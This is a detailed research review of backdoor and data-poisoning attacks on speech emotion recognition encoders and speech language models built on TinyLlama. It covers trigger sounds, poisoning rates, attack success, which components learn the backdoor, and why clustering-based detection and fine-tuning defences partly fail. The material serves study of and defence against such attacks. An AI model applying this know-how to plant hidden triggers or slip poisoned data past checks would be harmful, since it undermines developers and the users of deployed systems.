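The backdoor is still clear after this correction on three of the datasets. On CASIA it looks much weaker, and part of WavLM's 25 percent there may be ordinary confusion between emotions. The expected amount of confusion depends on how similar the classes are. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), image classifiers trained on clean labels mistook 6.1 percent of triggered dogs for cats but only 0.1 percent of triggered trucks for deer.

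Huang, Xie and Zhang don't report clean models' accuracy on triggered clips as a separate measure, because they say attack success already captures the malicious behaviour. They do show it for wav2vec 2.0 on CaFE, where the clean model still correctly recognised an average of 81.4 percent of each emotion's clips with the snippet present. This is good evidence that the snippet alone doesn't confuse the encoder.

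### An attack that may not produce "angry"

The poisoned version of the same model recognised only about 2.0 percent correctly when the snippet was present. Accuracy that low doesn't fit an attack with a single target.

Accuracy on triggered clips averages 2.0 percent across the seven emotions. A model that labelled every triggered clip "angry" would be right about all the angry clips and wrong about the other six emotions, for an average of 14 percent. With an average of 2.0 percent, the seven accuracies add up to 14 percentage points, so the model labelled at most 14 percent of the triggered angry clips "angry".

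The wrong answers are also too spread out to match the reported attack success. The table gives 75.9 percent for this encoder and dataset, which requires at least one emotion to have had 75.9 percent or more of its clips labelled "angry". The paper describes the wrong answers as concentrated on a few labels, but the examples it gives of large concentrations are 47, 40 and 38 percent.

The description of the confusion matrix doesn't give a poisoning rate, so the two results could come from models trained at different rates. If they don't, the researchers may have counted success differently from how they define it. Either way, the matrix is better evidence of an untargeted attack than of a targeted one. In a call centre, an untargeted attack would look like a malfunction, while a targeted one could raise false alarms about particular callers.

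### What poisoning costs in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy averaged 86.99 percent without poisoning and 84.63 percent with it across the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. This small loss of 2.36 points is an average over all poisoning rates up to 60 percent, whereas the attack success rates in the table are for 60 percent alone. The loss at 60 percent is probably larger, because accuracy falls as the poisoning rate rises.

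The loss also varied between datasets: 0.05 points on ANAD, 1.98 on CASIA, 2.83 on CaFE and 4.60 on the JL Corpus. In the worst case, data2vec on the JL Corpus, accuracy fell from 77.1 to 67.6 percent. The near-zero loss on ANAD is less meaningful because each video supplies about 170 one-second pieces on average, so even a heavily poisoned training set contains many clean examples of the same voices.

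A developer might not notice even the drop to 67.6 percent, because they would have no clean model to compare with and published accuracies on the same dataset vary widely. In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, the base version of data2vec reached only 49.3 percent on the JL Corpus. The base versions of wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and data2vec all scored between 35 and 54 percent on CaFE, CASIA and the JL Corpus.

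These scores are probably low because Ma and colleagues test each model on speakers who are absent from its training data. Huang, Xie and Zhang report much higher accuracies, which suggests that they tested their models on speakers from the training data, although differences in training may also explain part of the gap. If they did, their clean accuracies are a poor guide to how the models would perform on new speakers, and poisoning could do more or less harm for those speakers.

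### How success and accuracy change with the rate

To see how much poisoning the attack needs, the researchers varied the rate from 10 to 100 percent on the JL Corpus. Attack success rose for every encoder, but at different speeds:

| Encoder | Rate at which attack success reached about 80% |
|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Around 40% |
| data2vec | Around 50% |
| UniSpeech-SAT | Slightly above 60% |
| WavLM | Well above 60% |

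As the poisoning rate rose, wav2vec 2.0 was the first encoder to become vulnerable, but by a rate of 60 percent the attack succeeded more often on data2vec (88.2 percent) than on wav2vec 2.0 (82.6 percent). On this dataset, data2vec had both the highest attack success and the largest loss of clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy stayed fairly stable at low and moderate poisoning rates, then fell sharply. Poisoning reduces the number of correctly labelled clips and makes one label far too common. In a dataset with five equally common emotions, poisoning 60 percent of the clips raises the share labelled "angry" from 20 percent to about 68 percent. The model can then reduce its training errors by answering "angry" more often, even when the snippet is absent.

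At a 100 percent poisoning rate, attack success exceeded 90 percent for all four encoders, but clean accuracy was only 22 to 29 percent. A model that always answered "angry" would score close to this, with 20 percent accuracy on five equally common emotions, and would also have a perfect attack success rate because it would label every triggered clip "angry". With no clean examples of the other emotions left, fine-tuning does little to teach the model to distinguish clips with the snippet from clips without it, so these success rates are the least informative about backdoors even though they are the highest in the experiment.

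Training another model only on the clips that the attacker did not alter would be useful. If this model did as badly on clean recordings as the poisoned model, the drop in performance would come from having less correct data. If it did better, the false labels would also be lowering performance.

### Is 60 percent a low rate?

The paper's abstract reports high attack success under "low poisoning ratios", and its analysis describes all rates up to 60 percent as "low-to-moderate". Even its lowest rate, 10 percent, is high compared with other audio attacks. Xin and colleagues needed 5 percent for their bird calls and whistles. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes 5 to 10 percent as a higher rate that makes an attack less stealthy, compared with a voice-conversion attack that needed 1 percent.

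The size of the datasets explains part of the difference. Sixty percent of CaFE's 936 clips is about 560, and the number is lower if only the training portion is counted. Other attacks have altered a similar number of clips but mixed them into much more clean data. A single attacker could supply all of an emotion dataset small enough for one group to record, so a high poisoning rate is possible.

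The attack would be easy to spot. A developer who counted the labels in the JL Corpus would find "angry" on about two thirds of the clips instead of a fifth, and listening to a handful of them would reveal cheerful or sad voices labeled "angry". This check doesn't require finding the snippet or knowing anything about backdoors. At a 10 percent poisoning rate, only about 28 percent of the clips would be labeled "angry", but the attack is also weaker. The evidence is much stronger support for a warning about uninspected datasets than for a claim that the attack is stealthy.

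### Synthetic speech as a source of triggers

An attacker can use speech synthesis to easily produce identical trigger snippets, as well as the recordings that contain them. Huang, Xie and Zhang argue that this makes attacks much easier. Their experiments vary the encoder, the dataset and the poisoning rate but not the kind of trigger, so it's unclear whether a synthetic snippet works any better than a recorded word or a click.

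Ye, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Fake the Real*, replaced the whole voice instead of adding a sound to it. They ran clips through a voice converter, which keeps the words but makes them sound like another speaker. With 1 percent of the training data converted and relabelled, the attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on two networks for spoken commands and two for speaker recognition. Accuracy on clean clips fell by less than one percentage point. Ten listeners compared converted clips with the originals and found nothing abnormal.

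They also tested what triggers the backdoor in one of the speaker recognition networks. Clips converted with a different recording of the same target speaker triggered it between 92 and nearly 100 percent of the time, while clips converted to someone else's voice did so at most 12 percent of the time, and usually less than 2 percent. Real recordings of the target speaker never triggered it. The network had apparently learned to recognise the converter's imitation of that person, perhaps through faint traces that conversion leaves. Such a backdoor is less likely to be triggered by accident than one that responds to a common sound like a car horn.

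In *SPBA*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) planted several backdoors in one model using a speech generator that copies both the voice and the emotion of a sample recording. Male, female, angry, sad and happy voices served as separate triggers. With five triggers and 400 to 500 altered clips in total, attack success on spoken keywords was above 99.5 percent, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Listeners rated the altered speech 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.12 for the originals.

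Yao and colleagues got that result by changing how the victim's model was trained as well as poisoning its data. Someone who only publishes recordings would be limited to the weaker version of the attack, which uses ordinary training. In that version, five triggers needed 1,000 to 1,250 altered clips and succeeded 96 to 98 percent of the time.

Emotional voices may be less useful as triggers against the emotion recognition systems that Huang, Xie and Zhang attacked. Yao and colleagues found that angry and happy voices became effective triggers sooner than sad ones, and *EmoAttack* (2024), which changes the emotion of a recording but keeps the words and the voice, also worked best with intense emotions. But an emotion recognition model is supposed to report the emotion. Labelling an angry voice "angry" is correct, so a backdoor triggered by anger would have to produce a different label, such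 as "sad", which conflicts directly with the task.

A quiet snippet avoids this conflict, and because it is speech, a filter that removes only non-speech sounds may miss it. However, according to *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), software that rates speech quality can distinguish recordings with added sounds from clean ones, and speaker-verification software can help detect altered voices. An automatic check of the dataset may therefore catch a snippet too faint for a human reviewer to notice.

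## wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper in a speech language model

Huang, Xie and Zhang compared only self-supervised encoders, so their results can't show whether Whisper, which learned from transcripts, is easier or harder to backdoor. Fortier and colleagues applied the same poisoning to Whisper's encoder, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They also attacked four tasks instead of one: transcribing speech and recognising the speaker's emotion, gender and age.

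Each encoder was part of a speech language model, which lets people ask about a recording in ordinary words. Developers often assemble such systems from parts that different groups have trained, so the researchers also wanted to know which part learns the backdoor.

### From a recording to a written answer

The experiments used a modified version of an open system called SpeechLLM, which has three components. The speech encoder turns the recording into vectors, the connector converts these into vectors that the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer. The connector here is a convolutional network with three layers. Its output goes into the language model together with a written prompt, such as "What is the emotion of the speaker in the audio?" For a recording $a$ and a prompt $q$, the probability of an answer is

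$$P(\text{answer} \mid a, q) = L\big(C(E(a)),\, q\big)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $C$ the connector and $L$ the language model. The language model never receives the sound itself, so a click can change the answer only if some trace of it gets through both $E$ and $C$.

The language model is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The researchers kept all of these frozen and trained small add-ons called adapters, using a common method known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where TinyLlama would use a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

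$$W' = W + BA$$

Training changes only $B$, a tall, narrow matrix, and $A$, a short, wide one. If $W$ were 1,000 by 1,000, a $B$ with eight columns and an $A$ with eight rows would have 16,000 weights in total, compared with a million in $W$. The adapters can change how the language model responds to its input, but they have much less capacity to learn something new than the full model.

The researchers used the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM and trained only the top 15 layers of each. They used the medium version of Whisper and trained its whole encoder, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. They left out Whisper's decoder because TinyLlama generates the text. Any backdoor therefore has to work without the decoder, unlike in Bartolini and colleagues' attack.

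### A typewriter click with four targets

The trigger was a typewriter click lasting 220 milliseconds. The researchers mixed it into the speech at a random point and made it as loud as the speech itself. In terms of the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{power of the speech}}{\text{power of the click}}$$

this is 0 decibels. Anyone who listened to a doctored recording would hear the click, though they might take it for ordinary background noise.

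Some of the same researchers had already used clicks to attack speaker recognition. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) targeted up to 50 speakers in a single model, with success rates of up to 95 percent. When they varied the volume of the clicks, they found a trade-off between how well the clicks worked and how hard they were to notice. The experiments on speech language models used only one volume, so quieter clicks might work less well than those in the results below.

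| Task | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 5% | "This is a malicious sentence." |
| Emotion | CREMA-D (91 actors speaking 12 sentences in six emotions) | 7.5% | Angry |
| Gender | VoxCeleb2 (speech by celebrities) | 7.5% | Female |
| Age | VoxCeleb2 | 7.5% | 25 |

The researchers trained a separate system for each attack. Each poisoned example has only one false answer. For example, a happy clip with a click is labeled "angry" but keeps its correct transcript, gender and age. The system has to learn to answer one question wrongly when it detects the click and still answer the others correctly.

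For three of the tasks, the researchers doctored a somewhat smaller share of examples than the table suggests. They selected each training example with a probability of 7.5 percent, but left it unchanged if it already had the target label. With six equally common emotions, they therefore doctored about 6.3 percent of the examples. For gender, the figure would be 3.75 percent if half the recordings were of women.

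These rates are far below the 60 percent that Huang, Xie and Zhang treated as representative, but they apply to much more data. The LibriSpeech training set has about 360 hours of speech, and 5 percent of that is 18 hours. A script could add the clicks quickly, but an attacker would find it harder to get 18 hours of recordings into a dataset that someone else assembles.

The emotion results are also a better guide than the previous experiments to how a backdoor would work on new users, because the researchers used different CREMA-D actors for training, validation and testing. The backdoor therefore had to work on voices that were not in the fine-tuning data.

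### Attack success by encoder and task

| Task | WavLM | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 99.2% | 90.8% | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| Emotion | 93.7% | 97.9% | 74.1% | 99.4% |
| Gender | 94.4% | At most 96.3% | 75.4% | 96.3% |
| Age | 94.2% | At most 94.2% | 51.8% | 90.1% |

The HuBERT entries for gender and age are upper limits, because Whisper had the highest success rate on gender and WavLM had the highest on age.

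Whisper's training on transcripts did not protect it. It had the highest attack success rate on two of the four tasks, and both Whisper and WavLM exceeded 90 percent on all four. The exception was wav2vec 2.0, which was about as vulnerable as Whisper on transcription but much less vulnerable on the other tasks. Even in its lowest result, 51.8 percent on age, the click worked about half the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

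Nearly all of this success comes from the backdoor. Fortier and colleagues measured how often the click flipped an answer to the target, so recordings that already had the target label should not inflate the rates as they did in the attack on ANAD. For gender, the clean wav2vec 2.0 system was wrong only about 2 percent of the time, while the click flipped 75.4 percent of answers. For emotion, the clean system was wrong 55 percent of the time. If it spread those errors evenly over the five wrong labels, it would call about 11 percent of clips with other labels "angry" without any backdoor, still far below the attack's 74.1 percent.

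Smaller differences between encoders are less reliable. A tenth of the CREMA-D actors is about nine people, who would supply roughly 540 non-angry test clips. On emotion, the gap of nearly 20 points between WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 would be more than 100 clips, while the gap between WavLM and HuBERT would be about 23 clips. The results table reports one figure for each combination, with no measure of how much it would vary if the researchers retrained the system.

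The encoders' ranking also varies by task and by study. HuBERT had the lowest success rate on transcription but the second highest on emotion. In Huang, Xie and Zhang's experiments on emotion, WavLM was the hardest encoder to backdoor and wav2vec 2.0 was among the easiest, which is the reverse of their order here. A developer therefore can't choose a safe encoder from either table alone.

The first version of the paper, published in October 2025 as *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, gave a range of 90.76 to 99.41 percent in its abstract and described the success as consistently high. After rounding, those two numbers match the results for HuBERT on transcription and Whisper on emotion in the table above. Four other results in the table are below the range: wav2vec 2.0's three results on tasks other than transcription, and Whisper's 90.1 percent on age. The range probably summarised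 a smaller set of results, and it makes the attack look more uniform across encoders than it is.

The experiments cover one trigger in one system with a small language model, but other audio language models are vulnerable to other triggers. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used features such as background noise and speaking rate as triggers, with an average success rate of over 90 percent. Changes in volume had very little effect as a trigger.

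### Performance on recordings without the click

For transcription and emotion, the poisoned systems performed as follows on ordinary recordings:

| Measure | System | WavLM | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (lower is better) | Clean | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| | Poisoned | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Emotion accuracy (higher is better) | Clean | 61.2% | 57.7% | 44.6% | 61.5% |
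| | Poisoned | 64.2% | 51.2% | 46.7% | 70.4% |

Every poisoned system transcribed clean speech slightly better than its unpoisoned counterpart. There is no obvious reason why false transcripts would help, so the improvement probably comes from chance or a difference in how the researchers trained the two sets of systems. Someone who looked only at the word error rate on clean speech would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

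The emotion scores vary much more. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points with Whisper and fell by 6.5 points with HuBERT. Fortier and colleagues reasonably attribute such differences to natural variation. But with that much variation, this comparison can't rule out that the backdoor lowered accuracy by several points, as it may have with HuBERT.

On VoxCeleb2, the poisoned Whisper system identified gender correctly 97.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.6 percent for the clean one. Its mean absolute error on age, the average number of years between its answer and the true age, was 4.1 years, compared with 6.0 for the clean system. The backdoor was again invisible in ordinary test results, even though the click made the same kind of system answer "25" about 90 percent of the time.

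### Why transcription needed repeated clicks

One click was enough for emotion, gender and age, but did not work for transcription. The researchers therefore repeated the click throughout the recording at random intervals of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, which sounds more like someone typing. A ten-second recording would contain about nine clicks.

They attribute the difference to the kind of output each task requires. Emotion recognition produces one label for the whole recording, so a click anywhere can be enough to change it. A transcript has to follow the speech from beginning to end. They argue that a click influences only nearby frames, so the rest of the recording is still strong evidence of what the person said. Repeating the click extends its influence over the whole recording.

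This plausibly describes what the system learned, but the architecture doesn't impose such a limit. The Transformer layers in the encoder can combine information from distant frames, and so can TinyLlama. TinyLlama also generates one token at a time, as Whisper's decoder does, so once it has started the false sentence, the rest should follow fairly easily. The first word is probably the hardest step, because a click that may come several seconds into the recording has to outweigh the clear sound of the speaker's first word.

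Bartolini and colleagues did not have this problem, but their trigger always came at the start or end of the speech and only had to add words to the transcript, not override the speech. They also attacked a different model. Testing with one click at the start of every recording would help show how much the random position matters.

Repeating the click doesn't always help the attacker. In the emotion attack, it lowered the success rate by about 10 percent. The researchers suggest that the system may treat a steady series of clicks as noise when the task depends on the whole recording.

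An attacker who wants to replace a transcript therefore has to play the sound for the whole recording. This is harder than playing a single click, but typing is common in meetings and on phone calls. The experiments all used the same typewriter sound, so they don't show whether an ordinary keyboard would also trigger the backdoor. If it did, everyday typing could make a poisoned transcription system fail without an attacker present.

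### Keeping one component clean

In the main attack, the researchers trained the encoder, connector and adapters on poisoned data. They then ran six more tests to find out which of these components mattered, and afterwards tested the reverse case, a poisoned encoder in a system trained on clean data. They used WavLM for all of these tests and attacked only transcription and emotion.

In each test, the researchers trained some components on poisoned data and froze the others. The frozen components came from a system they had already trained on clean data for the same task. A clean encoder here is therefore one fine-tuned on clean data, which differs slightly from the original pretrained encoder.

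| Trained on poisoned data | Clean and frozen | Transcription: attack success | Transcription: word error rate | Emotion: attack success | Emotion: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None | 99.2% | 2.1% | 93.7% | 64.2% |
| Connector and language model | Encoder | 91.0% | 1.6% | 91.0% | 70.6% |
| Encoder and language model | Connector | 98.7% | 1.6% | 96.3% | 46.4% |
| Encoder and connector | Language model | 97.2% | 2.2% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
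| Encoder only | Connector and language model | 95.9% | 2.4% | 90.1% | 62.2% |
| Connector only | Encoder and language model | 59.0% | 2.2% | 85.3% | 56.5% |
| Language model only | Encoder and connector | 0.0% | 1.1% | 57.1% | 56.8% |

The word error rates and accuracies are for recordings without the click. "Language model" means the adapters, since TinyLlama's original weights never change.

Keeping one component clean made little difference. The attack still succeeded 91 percent of the time on both tasks when the encoder was clean and frozen. This matters to developers who freeze the encoder to save computing power, because they might assume that freezing it also protects them from poisoned data. The encoder's output still contains enough information about the click for the connector and the adapters to learn the backdoor. They apparently need very little, since the click hardly changed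 a clean system's vectors.

Protecting the language model reduced the attack's success rate on emotion to 84.0 percent, the largest drop in this group of tests. When the connector was protected, the success rate on emotion rose from 93.7 to 96.3 percent. There is no clear reason why protecting the connector would help the attacker, so differences of two or three points between these rows are probably due to chance.

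The same setup had the lowest accuracy on ordinary emotion clips, 46.4 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for a fully clean system. A developer with a clean system for comparison might well notice a drop of that size. But all seven systems had a word error rate on transcription below the clean system's 2.5 percent.

### Training one component on poisoned data

The encoder was the only component that could learn both backdoors on its own almost as well as the whole system did. The connector and language model were clean, so neither had learned to connect a click with a false answer. The encoder had to turn a recording with clicks into vectors that the rest of the system would interpret as the sentence "This is a malicious sentence." For emotion, it only had to produce vectors like those of an angry voice. The other components could then give the attacker's answer by processing these vectors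 as they had been trained to.

The connector did nearly as well on emotion, at 85.3 percent, but reached only 59.0 percent on transcription. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the connector can add new information, such as the presence of a trigger, while it converts the encoder's vectors. It is a small convolutional network that processes a few neighbouring vectors at a time. That may be enough to make part of a recording resemble anger, but the connector is poorly suited to replacing one whole sentence with another.

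When only the language model was trained, the backdoor failed completely on transcription and succeeded 57.1 percent of the time on emotion. The researchers suggest that because the language model's role is to put information from the speech into words, it can't easily respond to a sound that the earlier components have not marked as important. A clean transcription system can discard a click because it only needs the words, whereas a clean emotion system may keep more of it because it has to preserve other features of the sound.

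The adapters still contributed to the transcription attack when they were trained together with the connector, raising the result from 59.0 percent with the connector alone to 91.0 percent. The language model could evidently learn to respond to the click once the connector had learned to pass it on.

Only an exact match counts as a success, so the clicks could have damaged some transcripts without raising the success rate above zero. The test also covers only small adapters on a frozen model, and training all of TinyLlama's weights would give the backdoor much more opportunity to take effect.

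Fortier and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the most important component for learning a backdoor. The tests support this in that poisoning the encoder was enough, though it wasn't necessary. The comparison also favors the encoder because its 15 trainable Transformer layers probably contain many more weights than the connector and adapters. A larger connector might learn the backdoor better on its own.

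The difference between the tasks is also hard to interpret because the transcription attack used repeated clicks and a poisoning rate of 5 percent, while the emotion attack used one click and a rate of 7.5 percent. Those choices could explain some of the gap between 0 and 57.1 percent.

The safest of these setups against poisoned data freezes a clean encoder and a clean connector and trains only the adapters. This blocked this attack on transcription without raising the word error rate, but it was much less effective for emotion recognition, where the click still produced "angry" 57.1 percent of the time. A clean WavLM system would label about 8 percent of non-angry clips "angry" if its errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels.

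## A poisoned encoder reused in a cleanly trained system

At least one component was trained on poisoned data in both the main attack on the speech language model and each of the six tests that kept some components clean. To imitate a developer who downloads a poisoned encoder but has clean training data, Fortier and colleagues took one component from a fully poisoned system, froze it, and trained the other two on clean data.

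The encoder was again WavLM, and the trigger was the typewriter click. Before reuse, the attack had succeeded 99.2 percent of the time for transcription and 93.7 percent for emotion.

### Which backdoors survived

| Component reused from the poisoned system | Transcription: attack success | Transcription: word error rate | Emotion: attack success | Emotion: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.0% | 1.8% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
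| Connector | 0.0% | 2.9% | 19.1% | 69.2% |
| Language model adapters | 0.0% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 53.1% |

The transcription backdoor disappeared whichever component the researchers reused. They report that the gender and age backdoors also disappeared, but give no rates. Only the emotion backdoor survived, and only when they reused the encoder.

The developer would not have noticed the backdoor from ordinary test results. On audio without the click, the system with the poisoned encoder recognised 67.4 percent of emotions correctly, compared with 61.2 percent for a fully clean system, so a developer choosing between the two encoders on accuracy alone would have picked the poisoned one.

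The 19.1 and 17.2 percent for the connector and the adapters are close to the 17 percent expected from random guessing among six emotions. A better comparison is the clean system's false-positive rate, which an earlier version of the paper gives as 13.8 percent. (That is higher than the 8 percent expected if the clean system spread its mistakes evenly, so "angry" must be one of its more common mistakes.)

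The rates in the earlier version are consistent with a test set of 680 non-angry clips. If so, the system with the reused connector labeled 130 of them "angry", the one with the reused adapters 117, and the clean system about 94. The system with the reused adapters made more mistakes of every kind, which could explain its 23 extra clips. The system with the reused connector was more accurate than the clean system, so its 36 extra clips might be a faint remnant of the backdoor, or they might come from chance differences between training runs. Either way, the increase is much smaller than with the reused encoder, where the system labeled about 430 clips "angry".

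The zeros for transcription are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. When the encoder alone learned this backdoor, with a success rate of 95.9 percent, its vectors had to work with clean components. In the reuse test, the encoder's original connector and adapters had learned the backdoor alongside it, so its vectors did not have to. The encoder could have represented the click in a way that only those components responded to, and nothing in clean speech would train a new connector to respond to it.

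The result of zero applies to an encoder poisoned as part of a complete system. It isn't an upper limit for poisoned encoders in general, because Fortier and colleagues did not reuse the encoder that had learned the backdoor on its own. An attacker like the one Yun and colleagues study would instead train the encoder so that the damage survives reuse.

### How far the click moves the vectors

To find out why emotion was different, the researchers measured how much the click changed the vectors at two points in the system. They took the same clip with and without the click and passed both versions through the poisoned encoder. They then compared the outputs by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

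$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u$ comes from the ordinary clip and $v$ from the clicked one. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

At the encoder's output, the cosine similarity was 0.62 (an angle of about 52 degrees) for the transcription attack and between 0.77 and 0.87 (about 40 to 30 degrees) for the other three. The click had the largest effect on the encoder trained for the transcription attack, probably in part because that attack repeats the click throughout the recording.

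The researchers then passed both sets of vectors through the connector, which was trained only on clean data, and measured their similarity again. The two versions were now almost identical for transcription, gender and age. For emotion, the similarity was 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees. The connector had removed nearly all of the click's effect in the three tasks where the backdoor failed, but left some of it for emotion, where the backdoor survived.

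A made-up example with two numbers per vector, instead of WavLM's 1,024, shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder turns an ordinary clip into $(1, 0)$ and the same clip with the click into $(1, 1.27)$, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.62. If the connector uses only the first number, because that number holds the information about the words, it produces the same output for both clips, and the similarity of the outputs is 1. The real connector is a three-layer network and does more than drop numbers, but it can suppress a difference in much the same way.

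It is still surprising that the connector discarded the click so completely, because the clean training data contains no clicks and the connector was never directly trained to discard them. Perhaps the click moves the vectors in directions that ordinary background noise also affects, which the connector would learn to ignore. Testing this speculation would require comparing the click's effect with that of other noises.

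These measurements also show that the size of the change in the encoder's output does not reliably predict harm. The transcription encoder changed most and did no measurable harm after reuse. The harm possible at a similarity of 0.93 depends on how similar different clips normally are at that point in the system. If a happy clip and an angry clip by the same actor also have a similarity of about 0.93, the remaining shift is easily enough to change the answer.

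### Why emotion might be different

Fortier and colleagues suggest that the emotion backdoor survives because several emotions can be plausible for the same clip. A speech recording has one correct transcript, and training on clean data pushes the connector firmly towards it. A tense voice could be angry, fearful or disgusted, so a small leftover shift towards "angry" may be enough to change the answer. The similarity figures are consistent with this hypothesis, but the researchers didn't vary how ambiguous the clips were.

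There is good evidence that the clips are ambiguous. CREMA-D, the emotion dataset, came with a listening test with 2,443 participants. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that they recognised the intended emotion from the voice alone only 40.9 percent of the time. The poisoned systems were therefore learning a task on which people often disagree with the label.

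Age is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the age backdoor failed even though age is also hard to judge from a voice. The clean WavLM system was wrong by 5.2 years on average. The explanation may be that age is uncertain only within a narrow range. A listener might hesitate between 55 and 60, but "25" would still be implausible for most older speakers, whereas "angry" could be plausible for many tense voices.

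The amount of clean data may also matter. CREMA-D has 7,442 short clips, about 6,000 of them available for training, while the transcription system was trained on about 360 hours of speech. With fewer clean examples, a connector has less opportunity to learn which parts of the encoder's output to ignore. Repeating the transcription test with only a few hours of clean speech would help separate the effect of the task from that of the dataset.

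### Searching the training data for poison

Whoever first trained the encoder might have prevented the backdoor by finding the doctored clips in the training data. One well-known method for finding poisoned examples is activation clustering, developed for images and text in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). It relies on a backdoored network giving poisoned and genuine examples the same label based on different features. For example, the network recognizes a real speed-limit sign by its ordinary features, but labels a doctored stop sign "speed limit" because it detects a stop sign with a sticker. That difference should be visible in the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce.

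The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of its last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the examples by label.
4. Within each group, compress the activations to about ten numbers per example and split the examples into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of poisoned examples.

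The last step is necessary because k-means set to two clusters always produces two, even if all the data is clean. The most reliable test was to remove one cluster, train a new network on the rest, and use it to classify the removed examples. The network mostly gave clean examples the label they already had, and poisoned examples the label they had before the attacker changed it. Comparing cluster sizes is quicker. Clean classes usually split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, while the poisoned examples formed a separate cluster whose size matched their share of the class.

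Chen and colleagues separated poisoned from genuine handwritten digits with 99.97 percent accuracy when 10 percent of the data was poisoned. Clustering the raw images instead gave only 58.6 percent, so the separation came from what the network had learned. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural variety would lower the accuracy, which stayed at about 99.9 percent. Their explanation is that the network never had to tell a 7 from an 8 within the merged class, so the clearest division was still between poisoned and genuine examples.

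A speech language model that handles several tasks doesn't meet this condition. It has to report gender, age and the words spoken as well as the emotion, so it learns to tell apart the men and women whose voices it labels "angry". When Fortier and colleagues split the vectors into two clusters, the split followed the speaker's gender and both clusters contained a mix of poisoned and clean clips, except in the attack on gender itself.

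The poisoned clips did separate from the rest with four clusters, the number one would expect if clips divide by gender and then by whether they contain the click. But a defender wouldn't know in advance to use four. A system that also learned to report accent or language might need eight or more, and splitting clean data into that many clusters will produce small ones that look suspicious even though they contain no poisoned clips.

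The experiment is strong evidence only against using two clusters as an automatic filter, so the method may still be useful for speech. A defender could try several numbers of clusters and listen to a few clips from each, which would quickly reveal a cluster full of typewriter clicks. If the dataset includes gender labels, the defender could also cluster the men's and women's clips separately. This is worth testing because the four-cluster result shows that the vectors contain the information needed to find the poison.

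Activation clustering also can't help a developer who downloads the finished encoder and trains on clean recordings, because their dataset has no doctored clips to find.

### Retraining the encoder on clean data

However, that developer can unfreeze the encoder and fine-tune it. Fortier and colleagues proposed fine-tuning as a defence against poisoned pretrained encoders in their 2025 abstract, and tested it on emotion recognition in the version with the full experiment. They didn't test it on transcription because the transcription backdoor had already failed to carry over.

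They started with the system that contained the poisoned encoder and trained it further on clean data, updating either the encoder's top 15 layers or the whole encoder. The clean data was either CREMA-D, this time with correct labels, or IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted emotional conversations. They then tested every system on both datasets. For the two clean systems in the first row, "attack success" is the false-positive rate.

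| System | CREMA-D: attack success | CREMA-D: accuracy | IEMOCAP: attack success | IEMOCAP: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean system trained on the same dataset | 13.8% | 61.2% | 13.2% | 49.5% |
| Poisoned encoder, before the defence | 99.9% | 53.1% | 43.6% | 19.8% |
| Top 15 layers retrained on CREMA-D | 95.4% | 69.0% | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Whole encoder retrained on CREMA-D | 19.1% | 69.2% | 11.5% | 14.0% |
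| Top 15 layers retrained on IEMOCAP | 16.1% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 44.7% |
| Whole encoder retrained on IEMOCAP | 20.6% | 22.7% | 13.9% | 56.5% |

On CREMA-D, retraining the top 15 layers hardly weakened the backdoor, while retraining the whole encoder seems to have removed it. This is strange because the researchers froze the bottom nine layers while poisoning the encoder, so the top 15 are exactly the layers that learned the backdoor. Retraining the bottom layers too could disrupt the backdoor by changing the input to the upper layers, but it isn't obvious why that would matter so much.

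Within the same version, the paper reports identical attack success rates (19.12 percent) and accuracies (69.15 percent) for the system with the fully retrained encoder and the system with the reused connector. It also reports two accuracies for the poisoned encoder before the defence: 53.05 percent in this experiment and 67.44 percent in the component tests, where 53.05 percent is the accuracy for the reused adapters. A copying error seems more likely than two coincidences, so the claim that full retraining on the original dataset erases the backdoor is weakly supported.

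The starting point also changed, from 99.9 percent attack success for the reused encoder in the earlier version to 63.5 percent in the current version for what appears to be the same system. Eight of the ten emotion attack rates in the component tests differ between the versions, while the accuracies without the click are the same after rounding. The researchers may have kept the trained systems and changed how they tested the click. The current abstract no longer mentions the defence, and its figures can't be compared directly with the 63.5 percent.

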